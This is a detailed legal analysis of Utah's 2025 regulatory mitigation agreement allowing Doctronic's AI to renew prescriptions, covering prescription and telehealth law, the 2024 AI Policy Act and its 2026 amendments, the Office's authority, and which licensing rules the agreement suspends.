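# Utah's regulatory mitigation agreement for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals

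## How Utah normally controls prescription renewals, and how the pilot began

In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement that lets an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. The contract is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary deal in which the state relaxes named rules for one AI product and gathers data on the results. Utah makes such deals through its learning laboratory, a programme that the legislature created in its 2024 AI law and that the press usually calls a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the agreement as the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewals.

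Under the terms on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, such as opioids. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at about 190, most of them familiar medicines for long-term conditions. In the pilot's first stage, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Even with these limits, Utah needed a special agreement because ordinary state law leaves renewal decisions to licensed people.

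### Refills and renewals

Refills and renewals are different, although patients and officials often use the words interchangeably, as the state's own announcement does. A refill is a further supply that the prescriber authorised at the start. A physician who writes a 30-day prescription with eleven refills has approved about a year of the drug, and the pharmacist can dispense each month's supply without asking again. Under the Utah Code's *Refills of legend drug prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacist may in some cases dispense several refills of a legend (prescription-only) drug at once. A renewal is a new authorisation, for which someone has to decide again that the patient should keep taking the drug. The patient needs one once the refills run out or the prescription gets too old. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* is for patients who need a renewal, provided that both they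 and their pharmacy are in Utah.

During the pilot, Utah changed how long prescription refills stay valid. Sheard and Harvey (2026), in *Updates to Prescription Refills in Utah*, a piece for the state pharmacy board's newsletter, trace the rule back to 1985, when the Pharmacy Practice Act first let prescribers decide whether and when a patient could have a refill. In 1996 the legislature made refills for drugs that are not controlled substances valid for one year from the date of issue. That limit applied when Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Prescription Medication Amendments* (2026), known as H.B. 264, then raised it to two years for prescriptions written on or after May 6, 2026. The patient must still collect the first supply within a year, and the prescriber still chooses the number of refills. A prescriber who wants to see the patient sooner can set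 an earlier expiry date, for example by prescribing a 30-day supply with 12 refills that lapse after 12 months.

Some of the interruption that Doctronic offers to remove came from a one-year statutory limit on prescriptions, which the legislature has since doubled. A patient whose doctor uses the full two years needs a renewal half as often as before, without any AI, which leaves less for the pilot to improve. The practical effect depends on prescribers, who may well keep writing yearly prescriptions out of habit or caution.

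### Who may authorise a renewal, and what the pharmacist needs

Utah law applies its general rules on prescriptions to renewals and has no less demanding category of order for continuing an old drug. The refill statute describes what a practitioner may issue as "a new prescription for the same drug". The Utah Code's *Definitions* for pharmacy defines a prescription as an order issued by a licensed practitioner in the course of professional practice, or under a collaborative agreement in which prescribers let a pharmacist manage drug treatment. A practitioner is "an individual" with legal authority to prescribe and administer drugs. Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), notes that Utah has in recent years extended prescribing authority beyond physicians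 to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. All of these prescribers are people whose licences can be revoked.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a Utah pharmacist may make an exception and give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is currently using it and the pharmacy has it on file. The pharmacist may supply either 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. The refill is a temporary measure, and a licensed professional still decides whether to give it.

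Otherwise the pharmacist needs a lawful order before dispensing anything. An old bottle or the patient's word will not do. The Utah Code sets out the minimum contents of the order:

- the prescriber's name, address and telephone number
- the patient's name and address
- the date of issue
- the drug, with any directions and refills
- for an order sent electronically, the prescribing practitioner's electronic signature

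The prescriber's name also goes on the container label. Dispensing includes evaluating the order as well as carrying it out. In what the pharmacy statute calls a drug regimen review, the pharmacist checks the order against the patient's record for unreasonable doses, duplicate treatments, adverse reactions and signs that the patient is taking too much or too little.

An AI system can produce nearly everything on that list, but it cannot itself supply a licensed practitioner's name and signature. The agreement therefore provides for a named prescriber, a licensed clinician whose name appears on a renewal the AI has decided.

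In many primary care practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests with limited attention to each patient's recent laboratory results or vital signs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Office acknowledges that precise national figures on the depth of these reviews are scarce. Doctronic similarly writes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Patients often learn only at the pharmacy that a prescription has expired, and the pharmacist then has to follow up with the prescriber's office. Doctronic has an interest in describing the work as routine, but the description is plausible and helps explain why the company started with renewals.

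### Licensing, unlicensed practice and telehealth

The licensing law in the Utah Code defines the practice of medicine to include prescribing for any human disease or condition "by any means or instrumentality". That phrase is broad enough to cover prescribing with software. The definition also refers to action "by an individual", which leaves some room to argue over whether a program can practise medicine or only the people behind it can.

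The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* section makes it unlawful to practise a licensed profession without a licence or to issue a prescription without prescriptive authority. It is also unlawful to help someone else issue such a prescription or, except where the law permits it, to knowingly let someone else use one's professional authority. A company that let its AI renew prescriptions without the state's consent would therefore face legal trouble, and a physician who let the company use their name might too.

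A licensed clinician also commits unprofessional conduct by prescribing without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications (reasons the treatment could harm the patient). Under the version of the section in force since July 1, 2026, liability is strict in proceedings that the licensing authority brings, so the authority need not prove that the person meant to break the rule or was careless, unless another provision sets a different standard.

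A separate statute, the Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice*, covers remote care. It too is written for licensed providers, and it holds them to the same standards as clinicians who see patients in person. Before prescribing, the provider must take and document the patient's relevant history, establish a diagnosis and check for contraindications. The provider must also remain available for follow-up, keep medical records and, unless the patient objects, send a report to the patient's regular provider within two weeks. Nobody may prescribe by telemedicine based only on an online questionnaire, an email or a medical history compiled by the patient.

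That last ban came from H.B. 152. The legal blog Health Law Advisor expected the bill to outlaw prescribing by asynchronous telehealth alone, meaning without a live exchange between patient and clinician. An AI that questions a patient by text and then renews a drug comes close to the practice the legislature meant to ban, although Doctronic's system also consults pharmacy records. The agreement expressly addresses the ban.

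The Utah Administrative Code's *Telehealth* rule sets out more detailed procedures. Before each encounter, the provider must verify the patient's identity and location and let the patient choose a pharmacy. Before the first encounter, the provider must also obtain informed consent and clearly explain fees, privacy and the limits of the service. Patients must be able to reach the provider afterwards and obtain their records.

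### The Division and the Medical Licensing Board

Two bodies with very different powers oversee these rules. The Utah Code makes the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), part of the Department of Commerce, responsible for administering the licensing laws. The Division licenses health professionals, writes rules and brings enforcement cases, including cases against health professionals under the telehealth statute. Its promise not to enforce a rule therefore matters a good deal to a company, which is why the Division signed the agreement.

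The Medical Licensing Board supplies the expertise. The Utah Code (2026) gives it fifteen seats: ten for physicians, three for physician assistants and two for members of the public. The directors of the Division and of the state's AI office described the board's role as advisory in a letter answering its later protest against the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

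That seems right for the board's part in this agreement. Its members did not sign, their signatures were not needed, and they had no veto over the system that decides renewals. The board does have a veto over drug substitution. Under the pharmacy statute that H.B. 264 amended, the Division keeps a list of therapeutically similar drugs that pharmacists may substitute for one another when the prescriber allows it, and it may not add a drug if either the Medical Licensing Board or the pharmacy board objects.

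### Doctronic and the Office

Doctronic was already treating Utah patients before the pilot. According to its proposal, the company had been running since September 2023 and its system had handled more than 14 million chats. Users describe a health problem to the chatbot and get information about it for free and, by default, anonymously. They can also pay $39 for a live video visit with a licensed physician, from a network that covers all 50 states and includes more than 100 physicians in Utah. As the proposal describes this service, the chatbot provides information and a physician provides any treatment, whereas in the renewal service the AI itself decides whether the patient should continue a drug.

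Matt Pavelle, the co-chief executive, signed for the company. Adam Oskowitz, a physician, is a co-founder. Their proposal presents renewals as a first step. The company believes its AI could take on a significant share of routine care, including managing chronic conditions and conducting the first interview with a new patient.

Its counterpart is the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), which, like the Division, is part of the Department of Commerce. Zachary Boyd directs the Office. According to the National Law Review, before its agreement with Doctronic the Office had made agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing certain dental conditions.

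### From signature to announcement

The main dates run as follows.

- **October 23, 2025.** Boyd signs for the Office, and Pavelle signs for Doctronic seven minutes later.
- **October 24, 2025.** Mark Steinagel, the Division's director, adds the last signature, and the agreement takes effect.
- **December 2025.** The service goes live, on the best available evidence.
- **January 6, 2026.** The Department of Commerce announces the pilot.

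The launch date is uncertain. Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, reported in its story on the announcement that the programme "went live in December". *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, says it has operated since January 2026. Neither gives a day. Two state sources don't resolve the difference. The state's announcement describes the AI's prescribing in the future tense but the collection of data in the present, and a later update on the Office's web page says the tool has been in service for about three months but is undated. December is the more likely month, because Deseret News dated the launch separately from the announcement, while anyone working from the press release alone would naturally have assumed January.

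The agreement was signed in late October 2025, though much of the press gives a later date. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, a report on the Medical Licensing Board's protest, says that Utah entered the agreement on January 6, more than ten weeks after the signing, and the National Law Review also places it in January. The agreement lasts 12 months from the final signature, so its first term ran to late October 2026, not January 2027, with the possibility of one extension of up to 12 months. The state therefore had a binding contract, and probably a working service, before it told the public. The board has said that it learned of the agreement only when the tool was already available to patients.

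The signed copy that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted is still headed "DRAFT AGREEMENT". The heading appears to be left over from an earlier version, since the file name includes "Final Agreement" and the directors called it the final agreement when they wrote to the board. The relief becomes binding under the agreement once all the parties have signed, and all three did.

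## The 2024 AI law and whether it allowed this agreement

A state office can relax a law only if the legislature has given it that power. The Doctronic agreement cites section 13-72-302 of the Utah Code, which comes from the state's 2024 AI law, as its authority. It is debatable whether the section allowed the agreement when the parties signed it in October 2025. In its next session, the legislature rewrote the definition that the answer depends on, and the new wording fits Doctronic's arrangement much better.

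### What Senate Bill 149 created

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), known as S.B. 149, took effect on May 1, 2024. Under the law, a company accused of breaking a consumer protection law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. Anyone who provides the services of a regulated occupation, meaning one that needs a licence or certificate under the Department of Commerce, must disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. The legislature added that this section does not let anyone provide such services through AI "without meeting the requirements of the regulated occupation".

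Another part, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, established the Office and required it to run the learning laboratory. The laboratory's purposes are to study the risks and benefits of AI, encourage AI development in Utah, work with AI companies to assess whether existing and proposed regulations are effective, and recommend new laws. The Office chooses the topics, known in the Act as the learning agenda. It must report its findings to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before November 30 each year.

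The Act also lets the Office grant a company temporary "regulatory mitigation" through an agreement that the relevant state agencies join. Each agreement must specify the limits on the AI's use, the safeguards and the mitigation. The first term cannot exceed 12 months. The Office may remove a company at any time and for any reason, and the state accepts no responsibility for losses from a company's participation. Participation is not a state endorsement, although the Department of Commerce's January announcement of a "groundbreaking partnership" resembled one.

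The bill numbered these provisions as chapter 70 of Title 13, but they entered the Utah Code as chapter 72. The wording did not otherwise change before Doctronic signed. FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a copy of the codified section from January 2025, matches the bill, and the legislature's 2026 amendments still describe the section as the one enacted in 2024.

### Who qualifies, and how a company applies

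To be eligible, a company has to show the Office five things:

- the technical expertise to develop and test the AI responsibly
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- potential substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the identified risks of relaxed enforcement
- an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks
- a test whose scale, scope and duration are suitably limited in light of risk assessments

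The third test is easy to pass, since the company needs only "potential" benefits that "may" outweigh the risks. That is reasonable for an experiment meant to find out whether they do, but it means that patients' protection depends far more on the terms of each agreement than on the entry requirements. The Office may consult other agencies and outside experts about an application, but the Act does not require it to seek outside advice on eligibility. The Office did seek outside advice on Doctronic. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, a good number of which went into the final version.

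The Office set the procedure in rule R166-72, which took effect on July 9, 2024. The Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2024) requires an applicant to pay an application fee and an annual participation fee, complete a form and, if it is a company, have registered in at least one state. The Office may also consider whether other agencies have approved the mitigation, and it may refuse an application for any lawful reason. A companion section, the Utah Administrative Code's *General Participation Requirements*, allows the Office to demand reports and impose requirements on data use, disclosure and cybersecurity. The section on agreements defines mitigation only by referring to the definitions in the Act. It does not specify which kinds of law the Office believed it could set aside, although the Office could have done so by rule.

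The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the eight steps that healthcare applications now follow, from an informal conversation to signature. A company submits a proposal of two to ten pages and then an extended one, typically of 20 to 50 pages, which goes to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The Office also tests the product and looks for ways to make it fail. Doctronic's published documents are short by this standard. According to the National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026), the whole agreement is 24 pages long, including 18 pages for all three schedules, which contain the company's proposal and the drug list, among other material. The Office may have asked for less in 2025, or the company may have withheld confidential material from the public version.

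### The agreements with ElizaChat and Dentacor

Both of the Office's earlier agreements relaxed less than Doctronic's.

The first agreement was with ElizaChat, whose app lets teenagers talk about relationships, emotions and personal goals, according to the state's announcement of December 2, 2024, carried by TechBuzz News (2024). Those conversations might become mental health therapy, which only a licensed person may provide. The agreement leaves the ban on unlicensed therapy in place but gives the company a cure period of 30 days to correct an inadvertent violation before any penalty. If a violation happens, ElizaChat must connect the user with a licensed therapist, and it must have a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page adds that the app is to reach participating school districts in phases, with parental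 consent.

Dentacor's agreement followed in 2025. The company sends mobile dental hygiene clinics to shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing, where supervision requirements can limit the number of patients a clinic sees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor* page says that for 12 months Dentacor's licensed hygienists may use an AI tool that reads dental X-rays to help diagnose specific conditions. The hygienist and the AI must both confirm the diagnosis, and a dentist decides if they disagree. The agreement went beyond a cure period because it allowed hygienists to do more than before, though a licensed person still took part in every diagnosis.

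| | ElizaChat | Dentacor | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | December 2024 | 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Legal obstacle** | Only licensed people may provide mental health therapy | Supervision requirements limit what mobile clinics can do | Only licensed practitioners may prescribe |
| **Main relief** | 30 days to correct inadvertent violations | Hygienists may diagnose specified conditions with AI | The AI may authorise renewals, and the Division will not enforce certain rules against it |
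| **Licensed person's part** | Takes over if a conversation becomes therapy | Confirms every diagnosis | Approves every renewal in Phase One, then reviews afterwards, then reviews a sample |

The first agreement, with ElizaChat, is weak support for the third, with Doctronic, because ElizaChat had to correct any move into licensed work within a month, while Doctronic's product is meant to do such work. Dentacor's agreement is a closer precedent because the state also let someone do work that the ordinary rules restricted, but nobody seems to have tested that agreement's legal basis either.

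### The old definition and the new one

The 2024 Act defined "regulatory mitigation" with a list of four items. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), known as H.B. 320, replaced that definition with a longer one for "regulatory mitigation agreement", effective May 6, 2026.

| | S.B. 149, in force when Doctronic signed | H.B. 320, in force from May 6, 2026 |
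|---|---|---|
| **Permission to use the AI** | Not mentioned | The agreement permits use "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with it |
| **Restitution** | "when restitution to users may be required" | Removed |
| **Time to correct violations** | Terms for any cure period before penalties | Terms for any cure period "or similar remedies" before penalties |
| **Fines** | "any reduced civil fines" during participation | Reduced civil fines during the demonstration period |
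| **Anything else** | "other terms tailored to identified issues of the artificial intelligence technology" | Similar wording, with reporting requirements and safeguards as examples |

In 2024, the law defined mitigation entirely by the list. Since May 2026, every agreement must include the permission and at least one item still on the list, such as a cure period or a reduced fine.

H.B. 320 made other changes that matter for the pilot. It created the joint interpretation agreement, in which a company, the Office and the relevant agency clarify how an existing law applies to an AI product. This could suit a company that thinks it is already acting lawfully and wants the regulator to agree. Courts, public schools and universities, and local governments can now join either kind of agreement. The Office must also carry out regular audits while an agreement lasts, which the 2024 Act did not require.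 The bill allows two extensions instead of one.

Some of the changes loosened the law. The 2024 Act required each agreement to specify limits, including the number and types of users. Now an agreement "may include" these limits. The legislature also repealed the section that required companies to report consumer harm, privacy breaches and unauthorised data use to the Office immediately. Each agreement must now set reporting requirements that support the Office's audits, but how quickly a company must report an injury depends on what the Office negotiates.

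### Whether the power already existed

State officials have described their power broadly from the beginning. The ElizaChat announcement, issued almost a year before Doctronic signed, said that a mitigation agreement could include "limited exemptions from existing laws". In KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, Boyd said that the legislature had created a sandbox authority "so we can temporarily relax laws". In April 2026, two weeks before H.B. 320 took effect, Boyd and Steinagel told the Medical Licensing Board that S.B. 149 allowed the state to "temporarily waive specific regulatory requirements". The Office's broad reading predates the Doctronic agreement, so it was not invented to defend it. This consistency shows that the officials believed they had the power, but their belief cannot give the Office legal authority.

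The best textual support for the view that an agreement could waive legal requirements is a clause in the 2024 Act under which a company must still meet every legal and regulatory requirement "not expressly waived or modified" by its agreement. The legislature would have had no reason to include that exception if agreements could never waive requirements. The Doctronic agreement cites the clause and repeats it almost word for word. The bill's introductory summary also mentions "regulatory exemptions", though a summary carries less weight than the enacted sections.

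The purpose of the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Legislators wanted to know whether current regulations were effective and viable, and one way to find out is to see what happens without a particular rule. Reducing fines would hardly achieve that, because a company that knows its product breaks the law is unlikely to launch it, or to find partners, investors and insurers, merely because the fine will be smaller. On this reading, the legislature deliberately left the phrase "other terms tailored to identified issues" open, and in 2026 it spelled out what the Office had been doing under it. Senator Kirk Cullimore was the chief sponsor of S.B. 149 and the Senate sponsor of H.B. 320, which fits this account, but one legislator's part in both bills is weak evidence of what the whole legislature intended.

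The opposing reading is that the list covers only how the state enforces its rules. Restitution, cure periods and reduced fines all concern what happens after someone has broken a rule, and none of them makes the conduct lawful. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it, and permission to prescribe without a licence is different in kind from a smaller fine. The eligibility test mentions the risks of "mitigated enforcement of regulations", which also suggests that the legislature had enforcement in mind.

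H.B. 320 provides some further support for this reading. The legislature's examples of the open phrase were reporting requirements and safeguards, which are burdens on the company, and it put permission on a separate line. If the phrase had always included permission, the legislature could have added permission as another example. Courts also tend to assume that a legislature that adds words to a statute means to change the law, although legislatures sometimes amend a law simply to end an argument about it.

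A defender of the narrow reading can argue that the waiver clause exists to preserve every law that an agreement leaves alone. The clause does not say which waivers the Office may grant, so the answer has to come from the definition. That is a fair point, but it gives the word "waived" very little meaning. The word could refer to waived penalties, except that the clause is about waived "requirements", and being excused from a fine is not the same as being excused from the requirement.

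S.B. 149's warning about regulated occupations supports the narrow reading less than it first appears to. The warning covers only what "this section" permits, and that section concerns liability and disclosure. The Office's power to make agreements is in a different chapter.

Outside commentary does not settle whether the 2024 law allowed the agreement. A National Law Review article compares all three agreements and calls such agreements "not quite a safe harbor from all liability", but does not question whether the Office had authority to make them. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says the chief legal concern is an AI that practises medicine, and answers it by pointing to the mitigation that the agreement grants, which works only if the Office could grant it. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the pilot a significant departure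 from traditional state controls on medical practice, while describing the refills as legally issued.

Two other descriptions fit the narrow reading better. The law firm McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* gave waived civil fines as its example of what a company could gain from the laboratory. The Better Utah Institute's summary of H.B. 320 said existing mitigation agreements can reduce penalties or extend cure periods. It presented the joint interpretation agreement as the bill's new option but did not describe the permission as new. Either the institute's staff thought the permission already existed, or they did not notice it.

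The Office probably had the power it used, mainly because the waiver clause would make little sense otherwise. But this is less certain than the state's language suggests. The 2024 law did not plainly say that an office in the Department of Commerce could suspend the licensing laws for a piece of software, though the legislature could have written it that way and more or less did so two years later.

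### What depends on the answer

One clause of the agreement permits Doctronic to use its AI to authorise renewals, and others contain the Division's promise not to take enforcement action. The promise has the stronger legal basis. It fits the 2024 definition fairly well, since declining to penalise a violation is an extreme form of reducing the fine, and enforcement agencies usually have some freedom to choose their cases. The permission needs firmer authority because it is supposed to make the renewals lawful.

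The promise binds only the Division, and the agreement does not affect the legal remedies of people harmed by the AI, the wider public, or the rest of state and local government. If the permission is valid, none of them can object to a renewal merely because an AI authorised it, but if it is invalid, the renewal may be unlawful practice that the Division has agreed to overlook. This puts pharmacists in an awkward position, because they need a lawful order before dispensing and are not parties to the agreement.

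The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* plays down the permission. The Office says that it can set a rule aside for a limited time but cannot rewrite one, that the relevant regulator must also sign, and that the relief covers only state administrative enforcement. It adds that an agreement does not license an AI company to practise a profession, and that a licensed practitioner still issues each order, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. If a practitioner does issue each order, Doctronic needs the permission much less, and the agreement's wording is odd. It says that the company itself may authorise renewals using its AI, and never describes the authorisation as the physician's.

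In Phase One, the difficulty is mostly theoretical because a court could treat the reviewing physician's approval as the order. The pilot was still in that phase on April 21, 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. So for nearly all the time the 2024 definition applied to the pilot, no renewal should have depended on the AI's authority alone. In Phase Two, however, a renewal can go to the pharmacist before a physician has looked at it.

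H.B. 320 gives that later stage a much stronger basis in state law. It has no clause confirming agreements the Office had already made, so a determined opponent could still argue that an agreement made without authority in 2025 did not become valid in May 2026. The Office does not seem worried about this, since in its answers it applies the new section numbers to the Doctronic pilot as though the amended Act had taken over. It would have been safer for the parties to sign again after May 6, which would have taken very little effort. Extending the agreement from October 2026 would give them another opportunity, because the Office must decide on an extension under the new text. Neither version of the Act gives the Office any power over federal law.

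### When the Act expires

The legislature originally set the whole Act to last one year, with repeal on May 1, 2025. This was a poor fit for agreements that could last 12 months and be extended for another 12. ElizaChat's agreement, announced in December 2024, could easily have run past the repeal date. Under that schedule, Doctronic's agreement could not have been made, because the Act would have been repealed almost six months before the parties signed.

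A 2025 bill, S.B. 332, moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027, as the National Law Review reported. H.B. 320 did not change that date, which the Utah Legislature's data file for the bill still lists. A full 12-month extension of Doctronic's agreement would therefore outlast the Act again, running until late October 2027, nearly four months after the scheduled repeal. Unless the legislature postpones the repeal once more, the company would spend those months relying on an agreement whose authorising statute had been repealed.

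## What the agreement permits and which rules it suspends

All of Utah's concessions to Doctronic are in Schedule A, which is less than two pages long and makes up sections 15 and 16 of the agreement. Section 15(A) permits Doctronic to authorise renewals with its AI. In sections 15(B), (C) and (D), the Division promises not to act against conduct that a rule still forbids. Section 16 mostly concerns telehealth, and sets out which of a telehealth provider's duties the AI must meet and which it may skip.

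Most of Schedule A is closer to a promise by Utah not to penalize Doctronic than to legal permission. Such a promise protects the company less than permission would, because the conduct remains unlawful and others may still be able to act against the company.

Much of the commentary does not distinguish between waiving a law and waiving its enforcement. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that Utah's sandbox lets officials "waive laws". Sheppard Mullin describes temporary waivers or adaptations of the licensing, scope-of-practice and telehealth statutes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was more exact about its later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, writing that the state was waiving specific enforcement actions by the Division. Most of Doctronic's relief also takes this form.

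### The permission

While the agreement lasts, Section 15(A) allows Doctronic to use its AI to authorise prescription renewals to Utah-licensed pharmacists. The prescription must be verified and the patient must live in Utah, so visitors to the state are not covered. "Verified" presumably refers to the checks on identity and prescription history in Doctronic's proposal. Section 16(B) prohibits the AI from renewing any drug that is not on the formulary.

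Ordinarily, only a licensed practitioner may order a prescription renewal. Section 15(A) lets a company do so but does not name any law that it displaces. It also does not provide that Doctronic or its AI counts as a practitioner, or that the renewal counts as a prescription under the pharmacy statute. Both must be inferred, which is a weak basis for changing who may prescribe.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that this amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license". That fairly describes the effect of section 15(A), since the AI now does something that otherwise requires a licence. But Doctronic's agreement is less secure than a physician's licence, because the Office can end it without grounds, while the Division needs grounds to revoke a licence. Doctronic is also less accountable, because the rest of Schedule A removes much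 of the responsibility that a physician has to the Division for careless prescribing.

The promises that follow are a fallback in case the permission is invalid or too narrow. Careful lawyers often include one, so it is not an admission that the permission is doubtful.

### The promise on unlicensed practice

Section 58-1-501(1) of the Utah Code defines unlawful conduct as anything that Title 58, the state's licensing title, makes unlawful, including unlicensed practice and unauthorised prescribing. Such conduct is generally a class A misdemeanour, the most serious grade below a felony. Under the 2023 text of the penalties section, the Division can also fine an offender up to $1,000 for each instance. For unlicensed practice, the fine is up to $1,000 the first time, up to $2,000 the second time and up to $2,000 a day after that. The Division can also order the offender to stop, which would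 be worse for Doctronic than the fines because it would close the service.

In section 15(B), the Division agrees not to use these powers over Doctronic's AI prescription renewals as long as the company complies with the agreement. This applies only to renewals that fit the project overview in Doctronic's proposal, which became Schedule B. If the AI renewed an opioid or changed a dose, the Division could still use these powers.

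The Office's director can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the Division, but doesn't need the Division's signature. In effect, the director can widen or narrow what the Division has agreed to overlook.

Section 15(B) also cites R156-1-501(2)(b) as part of the definition of unlawful conduct, but the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *General Rule of the Division of Professional Licensing* lists that provision under unprofessional conduct, which only a licensee or licence applicant can commit. The provision forbids practising a regulated profession through a business that the Division has not properly licensed. A company with no professional licence could therefore hardly break it, though a physician working through that company might. The citation makes more sense in section 15(D), where it appears again.

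### The named prescriber

From Phase Two onwards, a renewal may reach the pharmacy before the named prescriber has looked at it. This would normally put the prescriber's licence at risk, because the licensing law bans clinicians from lending out their authority and from prescribing without enough information.

Section 15(D) removes most of that risk. The Division will not enforce certain rules against a provider Doctronic employs or contracts with, if the provider relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider.

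The list of suspended rules covers all of section 58-1-501(1) and (2), including the bans on gross negligence, practising beyond one's competence and violating generally accepted professional standards. It also includes the unprofessional-conduct sections for nurses, mental health professionals, psychologists, physicians, osteopathic physicians, physician assistants and naturopathic physicians. The list is broad because a clinician who signs without looking could break several of these rules at once.

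Two of the agreement's citations give the wrong title number. The printed text cites the sections for physicians and physician assistants as 59-67-502 and 59-70a-503, but the links lead to 58-67-502 and 58-70a-503. Title 59 is Utah's tax code. The error is embarrassing because the pilot relies mainly on physicians as prescribers, but it is probably harmless. A court would give effect to what the parties plainly meant, and section 58-1-501(2), which the agreement cites correctly, covers everything "defined as unprofessional conduct under this title", including conduct defined in the physicians' section.

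The condition about contact creates a bad incentive, because a named prescriber who never looks at the renewals keeps the protection. On a literal reading, one who notices an odd renewal and calls the patient or the pharmacist loses it, because the call counts as an interaction.

The condition reflects the sensible idea that a physician who takes part in a patient's care should be accountable for it in the usual way. Section 16(B) likewise requires any clinician who deals directly with a Utah patient by telehealth to hold a proper licence. Doctronic can avoid the problem by having some physicians serve as named prescribers and others handle escalations. Still, the parties could have protected prescribers who ask questions, which would have made patients safer.

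The clause has little effect in Phase One. A physician who reviews each renewal before it goes out does more than lend a name, so the word "solely" probably excludes that physician. The physician also needs the protection less, because they have exercised the judgment that the licensing rules require.

In its answers to common questions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that the licensing standards applying to them are "untouched". This is true only in that the standards have not been repealed. The Division, to which the Office directs complaints about a practitioner's conduct, has promised not to act against a named prescriber who did nothing except supply the name. A harmed patient can still sue, but a lawsuit is separate from licensing discipline.

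In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen argued that every renewal should remain attributable to a licensed clinician who meaningfully reviews the patient's circumstances. It wanted oversight to be "substantive, not symbolic". Section 15(D) does nearly the opposite by protecting clinicians whose role is purely nominal. The agreement relies instead on later review by physicians.

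### The telehealth duties

The telehealth statute in the Utah Code binds only licensed providers, so it technically did not apply to the AI. Section 16(A) of the agreement therefore says the AI must meet all the requirements for a telehealth provider, apart from listed exceptions.

In return, under section 15(C), the Division will not enforce the telehealth statute or its companion rule, R156-1-602, as long as the AI meets those duties. The promise is worded in terms of the AI, but it mainly protects the physicians behind the service, because the Division's telehealth powers extend only to people it licenses.

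If the AI follows the patient workflow in Doctronic's proposal, the agreement treats it as having met the duties that come before prescribing. These include checking for contraindications and establishing a provider-patient relationship, which normally involves giving the patient the provider's credentials. The agreement also treats the AI as having complied with the ban on prescribing from a questionnaire alone.

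If the AI follows the proposal's escalation protocols, the agreement also treats it as familiar with the medical and emergency services near the patient. The agreement waives two other requirements without replacing them. The AI does not have to generate or keep medical records or make them available to patients, and the ban on offering telehealth without an active licence in good standing does not apply to it.

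Some of these exceptions are modest. An AI cannot hold a licence, so the parties had to address that requirement. The ban on prescribing solely from a questionnaire might not have applied to Doctronic anyway, because its system also checks prescription records through Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. The substitute for knowing local services is weaker, because the proposal requires the physician who takes an escalated case to have a Utah licence, but a physician in Salt Lake City may know little about emergency care in a remote county.

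Dropping the duty to keep records is harder to justify. Software can record its decisions more easily than a busy physician can, and Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, though it does not promise to give the log to patients. The agreement gives no reason for the exception. Public Citizen, by contrast, wanted accessible documentation of what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.

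Section 16 exempts only the AI from the ordinary duty to keep records, so a physician who takes over an escalated case must still keep them. It also leaves in place the duty to report to the patient's regular provider. Patients with no regular doctor lose the most under the exception, because nobody receives the report. The pilot is likely to attract many of these patients because Utah has a shortage of primary care.

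The duties to meet ordinary standards of practice and to offer follow-up care also remain fully in force. So does the statute's requirement that a provider act within the scope of a licence, apparently through an oversight, because Schedule A does not list it among the exceptions. If that requirement is read literally, the AI can never comply, and the promise in section 15(C) depends on its compliance. The parties cannot have meant this, since they expressly excused the AI from having a licence.

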